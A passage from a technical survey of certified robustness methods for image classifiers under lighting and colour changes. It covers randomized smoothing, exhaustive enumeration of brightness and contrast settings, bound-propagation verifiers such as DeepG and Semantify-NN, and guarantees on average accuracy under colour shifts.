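Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A share of 50% gives Φ⁻¹ = 0, which means no protection. A share of 84.1% gives 1, and 97.7% gives 2. The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks too large for most other proof methods.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so researchers estimate it from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies. They then replace the observed share with a lower confidence limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.81σ.

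Certificates based on pixel noise are of little use against lighting changes. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 11.1. To cover that distance, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of at least 2.9, almost three times the difference between black and white, which would make any image unrecognisable. In tests by Voráček and Hein with σ = 1, a ResNet-110 had a certified accuracy of only 11% at radius 2.

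An ordinary network also classifies noisy copies poorly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of many smoothed models to this. The usual remedy is to train the network on images with the same kind of noise.

### The brightness certificate

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), Li and colleagues' method, randomises the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, it makes each copy of a photograph x by adding the same random shift ε to every pixel, which gives x + ε. The noise then has one dimension instead of 3,072, and it changes the image along the same line as the attack.

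The proof depends on brightness being a resolvable transformation, meaning that two shifts in a row equal a single shift if we ignore clipping: (x + b) + ε = x + (b + ε). After an attacker brightens a photo of a frog by b, the smoothed model still averages its predictions over lighter and darker versions of the original photo, but the random shifts are centred on b instead of 0.

The radius follows in four steps:

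1. Let S be the set of shifts t for which the network classifies x + t as a frog. Before the attack, a random shift lands in S with probability p.
2. After the attack, the shifts centre on b. To be safe, the proof has to find the set S that would lose the most votes. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, this worst set contains every shift below some threshold and none above it.
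3. For this set to win a share p before the attack, the threshold must be σΦ⁻¹(p).
4. After the attack, b + ε falls below the threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ). This is more than one half exactly when b < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same argument applies to darkening. To certify every shift from −0.4 to 0.4 with σ = 0.4, Φ⁻¹(p) must exceed 1, so the network has to classify the image as a frog in more than 84.1% of draws. With σ = 0.3, the requirement rises to 90.9% because fewer random shifts are as large as the attack's. If p is estimated from 100,000 draws with σ = 0.4, the observed share has to be about 84.5% for the lower confidence limit to exceed 84.1%.

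The certified radius is often smaller than it needs to be, because it is calculated for the worst case, in which all of the network's failures are on one side, either dark or bright. A real network is likely to fail on both very dark and very bright copies, so brightening the image moves some random draws out of the dark failures while moving others into the bright ones.

### Contrast and brightness together

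The theory in Li and colleagues writes the combined change as e^k(x + b), with contrast factor e^k. Applying (k, b) and then (k′, b′) gives

e^(k+k′) · (x + b + e^(−k) · b′).

The combination is still a single change of the same kind, but the second brightness shift is multiplied by e^(−k). If the attacker raises contrast by a factor of 1.4, a later random shift with standard deviation τ acts on the original picture like one with standard deviation τ/1.4. The attack changes the spread of the random draws as well as their centre, so the four steps above are no longer enough.

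The solution is to correct p for the change of spread first. With σ as the standard deviation of k, the corrected share p̃ is at least

- 2(1 − Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))) if the attacker raises contrast
- 2Φ(e^k · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 if the attacker lowers it.

If p̃ is all that is known about the vote, the image is then certified for every attack that satisfies

√((k/σ)² + (e^k · b/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

If p = 0.99, σ = τ = 0.6 and the contrast factor is 1.4, then k = 0.336. The corrected share is 0.986, and Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.20. The contrast term is 0.336/0.6 = 0.56. The squares of the contrast and brightness terms must sum to less than 2.20², so the brightness term must be below √(2.20² − 0.56²) = 2.12. The certificate therefore covers brightness shifts below 2.12 × 0.6/1.4, or about 0.91.

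The paper's results tables use the form (1 + c)x + b, and their b corresponds to e^k · b in the condition, so this shift of 0.91 becomes 1.27 in the tables.

| Contrast factor | Corrected share, from p = 0.99 | Limit on b in e^k(x + b) | Limit on b in (1 + c)x + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.986 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.878 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

Lowering the contrast is much harder to certify than raising it. When contrast is multiplied by 0.6, the random brightness shifts applied afterwards are effectively 1.67 times as wide relative to the original picture. Extreme shifts that were rare in the original vote become common, and they may account for all of the 1% of draws that the network got wrong.

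This makes the joint certificate much harder to obtain than the one for brightness alone. Suppose contrast and brightness may each vary by 40% in the tables' formula, with both noise levels at 0.6. The top class needs 86.2% of the vote to cover the corner with contrast factor 1.4 and a shift of 0.4, and 98.6% to cover the corner with factor 0.6. For brightness alone, 74.8% is enough at the same noise level.

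### Results of transformation-specific smoothing

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from scratch and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for two epochs. In both cases, they randomly changed the brightness and contrast of the training images and added a loss term that penalised differences between the network's outputs on different copies of the same image. All figures are for 500 test images per dataset.

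| Attack range | Dataset | Undefended, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 4.4 |
| | ImageNet | 74.4 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 45 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 82.4 | 45 |
| | ImageNet | 74.4 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 326 |

For brightness changes alone, almost every image that the smoothed model classifies correctly has a certificate. On ImageNet, it classified 361 of the 500 photographs correctly, and only 11 of those lack a certificate. With contrast changes added, 54 of the 361 lack one, as the stricter condition would suggest. At the noise level of 0.4 used there, the condition above requires about 99.9% of the vote to certify the corner with contrast factor 0.6. The fine-tuned network was consistent enough across lighting changes for 307 photographs to reach this level.

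The 0.1% error probability applies to each image separately. Among the 435 CIFAR-10 images certified for brightness, fewer than one certificate would be expected to rest on an overestimated vote share, so these errors hardly affect the total. The small test sample matters more, since with 500 images a certified accuracy of 70.0% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. The sample is small because certification is slow. At 326 seconds per image on one Tesla T4 graphics processor, certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about half a year. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses this set-up for pixel noise, certifying 500 ImageNet images at a 0.1% risk, though with 10,000 draws each.

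Raising the noise level σ lowers the share of the vote that a certificate needs, but makes the copies harder to classify. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with attacks of ±40%. The table shows their results alongside the vote share that the formulas above require.

| σ | Brightness: clean | Certified | Share needed | Contrast: clean | Certified | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
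| 0.3 | 73.2 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 58.4 | 99.9 |
| 0.4 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 71.4 | 63.6 | 99.4 |
| 0.5 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 68.6 | 65.0 | 98.3 |

For brightness, most images meet the requirement at the lowest noise level, so more noise only lowers accuracy. For contrast, raising the noise from 0.3 to 0.5 increases certified accuracy by 6.6 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the network for the joint attack with noise of 0.4 but certified it with 0.6, because they found that more noise during certification helps over wide ranges.

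Certified accuracy falls quickly as the attacker can combine more kinds of change. It was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.8% on ImageNet when the attacker could use Gaussian blur, translation, brightness and contrast together, even though contrast could vary by only 10% and brightness by only 20%. Blur and translation combine with the lighting changes into a single resolvable transformation, so the proof has the same form, but more parameters share the same margin.

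### Gamma correction and General Lipschitz

Because successive gamma changes multiply instead of adding up, Muravev and Petiushko draw γ from a Rayleigh distribution, which has only positive values, scaled so that half of the draws fall below 1 and half above. If the top class wins a share p, the certificate covers every γ between

√(log p / log ½) and √(log(1 − p) / log ½).

A share of 90% covers 0.39 to 1.82. On ImageNet, 63% of images were certified for the range 0.10 to 2.68, using 1,000 draws per image. That is the widest range that 1,000 draws can certify, so all 1,000 must have agreed for each of these images.

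TSS and the Rayleigh method both need a new derivation for each transformation. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, replace the derivation with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable transformation or combination of them. It bounds how fast the correct class can lose votes as the attack parameter β moves away from "no change":

1. Suppose the correct class currently has a share h of the vote. The program draws random settings and computes how quickly the probability of each one changes as β moves.
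2. It finds the worst possible network by sorting the draws by this rate and assigning the class to those at one end of the list until the share reaches h. The result is the steepest possible change in the vote.
3. It bounds this rate by a product p(h) · g(β), where p here is a function and not the vote share, and adds up g along a path from "no change" to the attack setting. If the total is smaller than ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h), where ξ is the integral of 1/p, the vote cannot fall to one half anywhere on the path.

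For brightness, the procedure has an exact solution that reproduces the radius σΦ⁻¹(h). For other transformations, p and g are estimates. Korzh and colleagues report that the curves hardly change once the samples are large enough, but the 0.1% error probability covers only the vote share, not errors in estimating p and g. Their certificates for these transformations are therefore slightly less rigorous than those from a closed formula.

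They also reran earlier methods for comparison and got results that differ from those in the original papers. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The earlier method is TSS except in the gamma rows, which use the method of Muravev and Petiushko. Its certificates for gamma from 0.10 to 2.68 also cover the narrower ranges.

| Attack range | General Lipschitz | Earlier method, rerun | Earlier method, original paper |
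|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | 70.0 |
| Contrast factor 0.6–1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62 | 59 | 61.4 |
| Gamma 1–2 | 66 | 54 | at least 63 |
| Gamma 0.5–1 | 66 | 61 | at least 63 |
| Gamma 0.8–1.4, contrast factor 0.6–2 | 62 | none | none |
| Brightness ±0.2, translation up to 56 pixels | 46 | 2 | none |

Compared with the original figures, the new method has no clear lead on brightness or on contrast with brightness, and leads by at most three points on gamma. One possible reason the reruns were weaker is that Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 draws per image instead of 100,000. With 1,000 draws, the proven share can never exceed 99.3%. If the joint TSS condition requires 98.6%, at most three of the 1,000 draws may disagree. Using fewer draws also explains most of the difference in speed. Certifying 500 images for contrast and brightness took 1,350 seconds with the new method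 and 1,675 with TSS, or about three seconds per image with either.

The main gain is in combinations that had no certificate before, such as gamma with contrast. Even for these, accuracy can fall sharply, to 9% for a contrast factor of 0.8 to 1.2 combined with translations of up to 25 pixels. Korzh and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing, where the random copies differ so much that the correct class often gets less than half of the vote.

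None of these results covers hue or saturation, although hue would be easy in theory. Hue shifts that wrap around the colour wheel add up, so if the random shifts cover the whole wheel evenly, an attack does not change their distribution. The vote shares would then be the same for every hue, with no radius to compute, but the model could not use hue at all.

### Transformations that do not merge

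Some changes are not resolvable. Pixelating a picture twice, for example, does not generally give the same result as pixelating it once at another strength. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such cases by training a second neural network, the surrogate, to imitate the transformation. The surrogate has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into an altered image. Because the parameter's code is added to the image's code, the surrogate behaves partly like a resolvable transformation. A second source of noise, added to the sum of the codes, accounts for the part of its behaviour that is not resolvable.

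If σ₁ is the noise on the parameter and σ₂ the noise on the codes, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p)/M, where M is the largest value over the attack range of

√(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

The residual r measures how far the surrogate is from being resolvable. If r is zero, the radius is σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), as for brightness. If r/σ₂ equals 1/σ₁, the radius shrinks by 29%. Adding more noise to the codes reduces this shrinkage but makes the copies harder to classify.

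A certificate for the surrogate is useful only if the surrogate imitates the real transformation closely. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's output is always within ε of the real transformation's output in ℓ2 distance, the certified radius for the real transformation is at least (1 − Aε) times the surrogate's, where A depends on the surrogate and not on the classifier. The guarantee therefore holds only if the value used for ε bounds this distance over the whole attack range.

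On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 45.3% of images against pixelation and 44.6% against zoom blur, for which earlier methods had no certificates. For contrast and brightness changes within ±0.4, it certified 82.5%, compared with 82.4% for TSS. The GSmooth paper reported no ImageNet results, but Korzh and colleagues ran the method on ImageNet and measured 67% for brightness and 62% for contrast and brightness together.

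Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, object that TSS-type certificates cover only transformations chosen in advance. They instead shape the noise according to how an image's nearest neighbours in a dataset differ from one another. The certified region then follows variation found in the data, but it cannot be stated as a limit such as "any brightness shift up to 0.4". *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) averages a classifier's predictions over artificially generated views of radar images. It reports higher accuracy under attack than with pixel noise, which is not a certificate.

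### Clipping breaks the brightness proof

The brightness proof fails for images in any ordinary file format because pixel values are clipped, so two successive shifts no longer combine into one. For example, if an attacker brightens a pixel at 0.8 by 0.4, clipping limits it to 1. If the smoothed model then applies a random shift of −0.4, the pixel ends at 0.6, whereas the proof assumes that the two shifts cancel and return it to 0.8.

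The error matters because the certificate is based on how the network classifies the original picture and its evenly lightened and darkened versions. After clipping, the smoothed model votes on different pictures, in which the bright areas have lost their detail, and the original vote contains no information about how the network classifies these. For an attack range of ±0.4, the certificate strictly applies only to pictures whose values all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes almost every photograph.

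Li and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out clipping, and say that most of the methods they compare with do the same. Their certified accuracies of 87.0% and 70.0% therefore assume an attacker who can feed the network pixel values as high as 1.4 and as low as −0.4. The certific ​ates do not prove that a smoothed model resists clipped shifts, although it may well do so.

They suggest treating the two clipping limits as additional parameters of the transformation but report no results for this. Their method for rotation is an alternative. Rotation isn't resolvable either, because rotating an image requires estimating values between pixels, so they test many angles and use pixel noise to certify a small ℓ2 ball around each rotated image. If the balls cover the rotated images at every angle in the range, the whole range is certified. The argument works for any transformation that changes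 pixel values continuously, including clipped brightness changes.

On a 224 × 224 image, changing the brightness by 0.001 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.39, so about 310 brightness settings would be enough to bring every shift between −0.4 and 0.4 within 0.5 of a tested one. That is feasible, but the pixel noise would lower accuracy. The ImageNet model certified for rotations of up to 30° used noise with σ = 0.5. Its clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 72.2% for the brightness model, and its certified accuracy was 30.4%. Some of this loss comes from rotation itself, so a model for clipped brightness might do better, but it would probably not match the published brightness figures.

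### Rounding and floating-point error

Gamma changes avoid clipping, but their results are still rounded to 8 bits per colour. Muravev and Petiushko measured the rounding error from two successive gamma changes and found ℓ2 limits of about 0.2 that hold in 90% of cases. They then smoothed twice, using the model to classify many copies with pixel noise for each random gamma, so that an error of this size cannot change the outcome.

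Double smoothing takes a lot of computation, since even 40 gamma draws with 50 noisy copies each require 2,000 classifications. With so few gamma draws, the proof has little margin. Even if all 40 agree, they establish a share of only 84%. The researchers then subtract 11 points, mostly for the 10% of cases in which the rounding error may exceed the limit, which leaves 73%.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81% without rounding to between 13% and 33% with it, even though the gamma ranges with rounding were much narrower (0.71 to 1.33 or 0.86 to 1.15, instead of 0.15 to 2.44). The 33% result also allows a 1% error probability at the sampling steps, compared with 0.1% for the 81% result. Because the rounding limit comes from the training images as a group, the certificates with rounding cover typical images but are not guaranteed to hold for each one.

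The same fix would not work for clipped brightness, because clipping errors are far larger than rounding errors. If clipping changes a tenth of the values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 each, the ℓ2 error is about 3.5, well beyond what pixel noise can certify.

Computers also round during calculations because they store numbers with limited digits. These errors are tiny, but Voráček and Hein show that a classifier can be designed so that they produce false certificates. Their simplest example takes a single pixel value, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original value. The check almost always succeeds when the value came from adding noise to 210/255, but rounding errors make it fail more than half the time when the value came from adding noise to 0. Smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the smoothed classifier gives a different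 answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The trick also works on whole images. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though an attack within a distance of 1 succeeds on every one of those images. A dishonest manufacturer who knew the test images could use such a classifier to pass an official robustness test.

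To fix this, they round each noisy pixel to a whole number on the 0–255 scale, extended at both ends so that little noise is cut off, and draw these whole numbers directly. This takes almost no extra time if the program reuses the same noise for all images (9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82). Certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points for the ordinary networks they tested, so floating-point error seems to matter mainly when someone designs a classifier to exploit it.

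Voráček and Hein studied pixel noise, but the remedy should also work for brightness changes. If the attack and the random shifts are both whole numbers of brightness levels, they add without rounding error, as long as the model accepts values outside 0 to 255. Contrast changes multiply pixel values and usually produce fractions, so rounding would still break the proof for contrast.

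## Certificates from enumeration and from bounds on the network

Whole-number brightness levels also allow a much simpler proof, which is to run the classifier on every picture the attacker could make. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built VeriVis to do this in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. An image file with 8 bits per colour can hold only whole values from 0 to 255, so every fractional brightness shift rounds to the same picture as the nearest whole one. An attack range of ±0.4 covers shifts of up to 102 levels in either direction, or 205 pictures including the original. If the classifier labels all 205 correctly, no brightness attack in the range can fool it on that photograph.

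### Checking all 205 pictures

The proof uses only the classifier's outputs, so it applies to any deterministic classifier, including one trained with GAT, and it has no error probability. The program clips each picture before classifying it, so the proof also covers clipping, which the smoothing proof leaves out. When an image fails the check, the program has found a picture that the classifier misclassifies. No image is left undecided, so certified accuracy, worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack are equal.

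Checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 2.05 million runs of the network. Randomized smoothing needs about as many to certify 20 images with 100,000 copies each. Pei and colleagues tested 200 shifts of one ImageNet photograph in 5 seconds on a 2017 laptop with VGG-19, a large older network. Enumeration suits smoothed models less well, because each of the 205 pictures needs its own vote. At 45 seconds per vote, one ImageNet photograph would take about two and a half hours, and the result would again hold only with high probability.

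Pei and colleagues ran the brightness check on ten photographs with six undefended ImageNet networks. On average, 22 to 43 of the 200 shifts changed a network's label, and 82 changed the answer of Google's commercial image-recognition service. In an example they plotted, the failing shifts followed no obvious pattern, so testing only the darkest and brightest pictures would not be enough. Enumeration also found up to 64.8 times as many failing shifts as a gradient attack. That ratio is little evidence of which images are robust, since an attacker needs only one failing shift and a gradient search is not designed to list them all.

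The guarantee covers only edits to a stored picture, because rounding no longer limits the choices to 205 if an attacker can feed fractional pixel values straight into the network. Li and colleagues treat brightness as a real number, which is probably why they report no enumeration result for it.

### How the count grows

Checking contrast changes requires many more pictures because each of the 256 possible pixel values moves to a new level at its own set of contrast factors. Pei and colleagues count up to 32,512 factors between 0.5 and 2 that can produce a new picture. Checking them with VGG-19 took 225 seconds per photograph, or about 7 milliseconds per factor. The same count gives at most about 22,000 factors for contrast changes of ±40%. If the program rounds the picture after the contrast change and then applies 205 brightness shifts, the total is about 4.5 million pictures, which would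 take nearly nine hours per photograph at the same speed.

Neither count depends on the size of the image, because pixels with the same value always change together. The count for hue does depend on image size, because differently coloured pixels change at different angles as the colour wheel turns. A vivid pixel passes through up to 6 × 255 = 1,530 stored colours in a full turn. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so hue alone could produce about 1.6 million versions of it.

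An editing program that offers only whole steps produces fewer pictures, but the total is still the product of the number of settings on each control. The table adds one control at a time, with an assumed time of 7 milliseconds per picture.

| Control added | Settings | Pictures to check | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4, in whole levels | 205 | 205 | 1.4 seconds |
| Contrast ±40%, in steps of 1% | 81 | 16,605 | 2 minutes |
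| Hue, in whole degrees | 360 | 5,977,800 | 12 hours |
| Saturation ±40%, in steps of 1% | 81 | 484,201,800 | 39 days |

Checking each control separately would be much faster but would not prove anything about combinations. When Pei and colleagues combined brightness, blurring and translation, they found more failures than the separate counts would suggest.

### Interval and linear bounds

Bounding methods cover infinitely many settings in one calculation by following ranges of values through the network. For example, if an image has a single pixel at 0.5 and brightness can shift by up to ±0.4, the pixel x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The example network has two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first receives x and the second x − 0.5. The frog score minus the ship score equals the first neuron's output minus the second's.

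This margin equals x for values up to 0.5, and stays at 0.5 above that. It never falls below 0.1, so the network always answers "frog". Three methods try to prove this:

- **Interval bounds** give each neuron a lowest and a highest output. The first lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so the margin could be as low as 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and the proof fails. The calculation combines the first neuron's output for the darkest picture with the second's for the brightest, which cannot occur together.
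- **Linear bounds**, also called linear relaxations, keep x in the formulas. The second neuron's output never rises above the straight line (x − 0.1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. The margin is therefore at least x − (x − 0.1)/2 = (x + 0.1)/2. Its lowest value is 0.1, and the proof succeeds.
- **Splitting** divides the range and bounds each part separately. With x between 0.1 and 0.5, interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.1 − 0. With x between 0.5 and 0.9, they give at least 0.5 − 0.4. Both are 0.1, so even interval bounds succeed.

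Linear bounds become looser as the range of shifts widens. In the example, the straight line lies up to 0.2 above the second neuron's true output, and this gap doubles if the range doubles. More neurons also switch between zero and positive output over a wider range, and each adds a gap.

Depth makes the error worse because each layer takes the previous layer's loose ranges as input. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times too wide, ten layers would make them about 58 times too wide. The network may still be robust, but the calculated margin becomes negative long before the real one does.

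### Colour changes as extra network layers

Most tools for computing such bounds were designed for norm-bounded attacks. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) adapted them to colour and lighting with Semantify-NN, which adds layers in front of the network to perform the colour change. The input to the combined network is the attack parameter, such as a single hue shift, and the photograph's pixel values are constants in the new layers.

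Clipping fits into this scheme exactly, since a value v clipped to the range from 0 to 1 equals ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). For example, 1.2 becomes 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. Hue is also made of straight pieces. If h runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, the strength of red in a fully vivid colour is

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

This stays at 1 from red to yellow, falls to 0 at green, stays there until blue, and returns to 1 at magenta.

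Mohapatra and colleagues tested fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, and small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the image. The table gives the average shift that a certificate covers, with hue in degrees and the other two on a scale of 0 to 1. The traffic-sign results use GTSRB, a German dataset. "Pixel ranges" means converting the colour change into a separate range for every pixel. The last column gives the average size of the smallest successful shift that a grid search found.

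| Change and network | Pixel ranges | Colour layers | Colour layers, split range | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue: CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.2° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| Hue: CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue: traffic signs | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation: CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation: CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
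| Saturation: traffic signs | 0.010 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness: CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.0004 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness: CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness: traffic signs | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the certified averages come within about 10% of the attack results, except for hue on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. These certificates cover hue and saturation, which the smoothing results above do not.

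But the figures are averages, so they don't give the share of images certified over any fixed range. They also cover attacks that target one randomly chosen wrong class, and an attacker who accepts any wrong class may need a smaller shift. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 60–70% of unaltered images correctly. Adding recoloured and relit pictures to the training data slightly raised the certified averages for traffic signs, for example from 139° to 144° for hue.

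Some ranges must be split, however tight the individual bounds are. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a linear method certifies a set of pictures in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those pictures. For brightness without clipping, this adds no requirement, because averaging two brightened copies gives another brightened copy. But averaging a photograph with a copy whose hue is rotated by half a turn makes every pixel grey. A single pass over the whole colour wheel can therefore succeed only if the network also classifies the grey picture correctly.

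### DeepG and wide lighting ranges

In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG for rotation, scaling and similar changes, alone or combined with brightness and contrast. Earlier methods bounded each step of a transformation separately and lost precision every time. DeepG instead finds one pair of lines for each pixel that encloses its value under the whole transformation. Their worked example, a pixel in a digit rotated by up to 45°, shows how it finds the lower line:

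1. It samples some angles φ (in radians) and fits a line close below the pixel values at those angles, here 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. It calculates how far the true value could fall below this line between the samples, using a limit on how fast the value can change. The result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. It lowers the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, holds for every angle in the range.

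A standard verifier then carries these bounds through the network. On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 54.4% of correctly classified images, or about 40% of all images, against rotations of up to 1° combined with 1% changes in scale and contrast, and brightness shifts of up to 0.001. Interval bounds certified none. These lighting changes are tiny, since a brightness shift of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level and would disappear when an image file is saved.

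Wider ranges quickly reduced the certified share. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepG certified 72.0% of correctly classified images with contrast changes of 2% and brightness shifts of 0.001, combined with small geometric changes. On a second network, with contrast changes of 5%, brightness shifts of 0.01 and larger rotations and scalings, it certified 34.0%. A random attack did not fool the second network on any of the images, so most of the missing certificates are probably due to loose bounds.

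Li and colleagues ran both methods on much wider lighting ranges. With contrast and brightness each varying by up to 30%, DeepG and interval bounds both certified 0.0% of CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, DeepG certified at most 0.4% and interval bounds 0.0%. Without clipping, a pixel's value is a linear function of the contrast factor and the brightness shift, so DeepG's linear bounds on the pixels can't explain its low rates. These must come from bounding the network or from the limit of 1,000 seconds per image in these runs.

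Semantify-NN did better on MNIST, with up to 74% certified for contrast changes of 5% and brightness shifts of 50%. Its certificates account for clipping, which Li and colleagues leave out of the 97.6% they report for their smoothed model with both changes at 50%.

Training affects how easily a network can be certified. For translations of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of correctly classified images after ordinary training and 46.5% when the training images included random translations. Adding ℓ∞ adversarial training raised this to 77.0%. Balunović and colleagues explain that the bounds let each pixel vary somewhat, which acts like noise in the network's input. The same combination might help with lighting certificates, but they did not test it for lighting alone.

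### Lighting certificates and network sizes since 2024

Recent work has applied lighting checks to aircraft and cars, though with small networks or narrow ranges. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) represents brightness as one extra input neuron connected to every pixel, which can cover brightness and small pixel changes together. Contrast is harder to encode because it multiplies the pixels and most verifiers handle only linear operations, so either the image or the contrast factor has to stay fixed.

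*VerifIoU* (2024) checks networks that locate an object in an image. Its runway network has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, followed by three small fully connected layers. It considers brightness shifts of up to 0.02, which is about five steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports checks that take under a second, with images at 50% to 150% of their original brightness. However, these images came from randomly relit datasets, so the result is not directly a proof for every brightness level in that range.

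Geometric changes have received more attention. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces DeepG's single straight lines with lines made of joined straight segments, which fit the pixel values more closely. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, found that this approach scales poorly to large networks. Their method, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times faster. It scales to TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 images, but covers only rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, not lighting.

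The largest network in the 2019 DeepG tests was a ResNet-18 with 558,000 neurons, which classified 40.2% of images correctly. DeepG certified 82.2% of those correctly classified images, but only for rotations of up to 2°, and it took about 28 minutes per image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even in leading verification competitions, the segmentation networks, which label every pixel, have fewer than a million parameters. The ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues certified by smoothing has about 25 million.

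Massena and colleagues avoid the layer-by-layer calculation by building networks whose scores cannot change faster than a fixed rate L. If the top score leads the next by a margin M, no change of ℓ2 size below M/(√2 · L) can alter the label. They certify street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds, but the certificates cover norm-bounded changes. With L = 1, certifying a brightness shift of 0.2 on even a small CIFAR-10 image would require a margin of 15.7.

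Enumeration has no comparable limit on network size. VGG-19, which Pei and colleagues checked on a laptop in 2017, has about 144 million parameters.

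## Guarantees for average accuracy and for variation learned from data

Enumeration, bounding and smoothing each give a guarantee for one photograph under changes described by one formula. A company that sorts a million photographs a day may care more about how many extra errors a change of lighting will cause in total. Formulas also leave out much of what light does in practice, such as brightening some pixels and darkening others when a lamp moves from one side of a cup to the other. Researchers have devised guarantees for both situations, but they often report them as "certified accuracy", a term also used for proofs about single photographs, where it has a different meaning.

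### Average accuracy when colours shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a limit on how much accuracy a model can lose when the colours of its test photographs shift as a group. Their model applies one random colour change to each photograph and runs the network once, without taking a vote, so it is about as fast as an undefended network.

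The colour change multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then divides every value by the largest one in the picture. With θ = (1, −1, 0), red doubles and green halves before the division. The division keeps all values between 0 and 1 without clipping, so applying two colour changes in a row is the same as applying one with their parameters added, apart from rounding. The size of a change is the length of θ, √(θ_R² + θ_G² + θ_B²).

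The guarantee covers a Wasserstein ball, which is a set of altered photograph collections (strictly, of probability distributions). The ball of radius ε contains every altered collection whose Wasserstein distance from the original collection is at most ε. To define this distance, each original photograph is paired with an altered one that has the same label and that a colour change can produce from it. The distance is the average size of these changes under the pairing that makes the average smallest. For example, shifting half of the photographs by 0.2 and leaving the rest alone gives a distance of at most 0.1.

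If the model's random changes have standard deviation σ, then for every collection in the ball

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before − (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

The proof takes two steps:

1. When one photograph shifts by θ, the model's random changes centre on θ instead of 0. The chance of a correct answer can differ by no more than the part of the two bell curves that does not overlap, which is 2Φ(‖θ‖/2σ) − 1.
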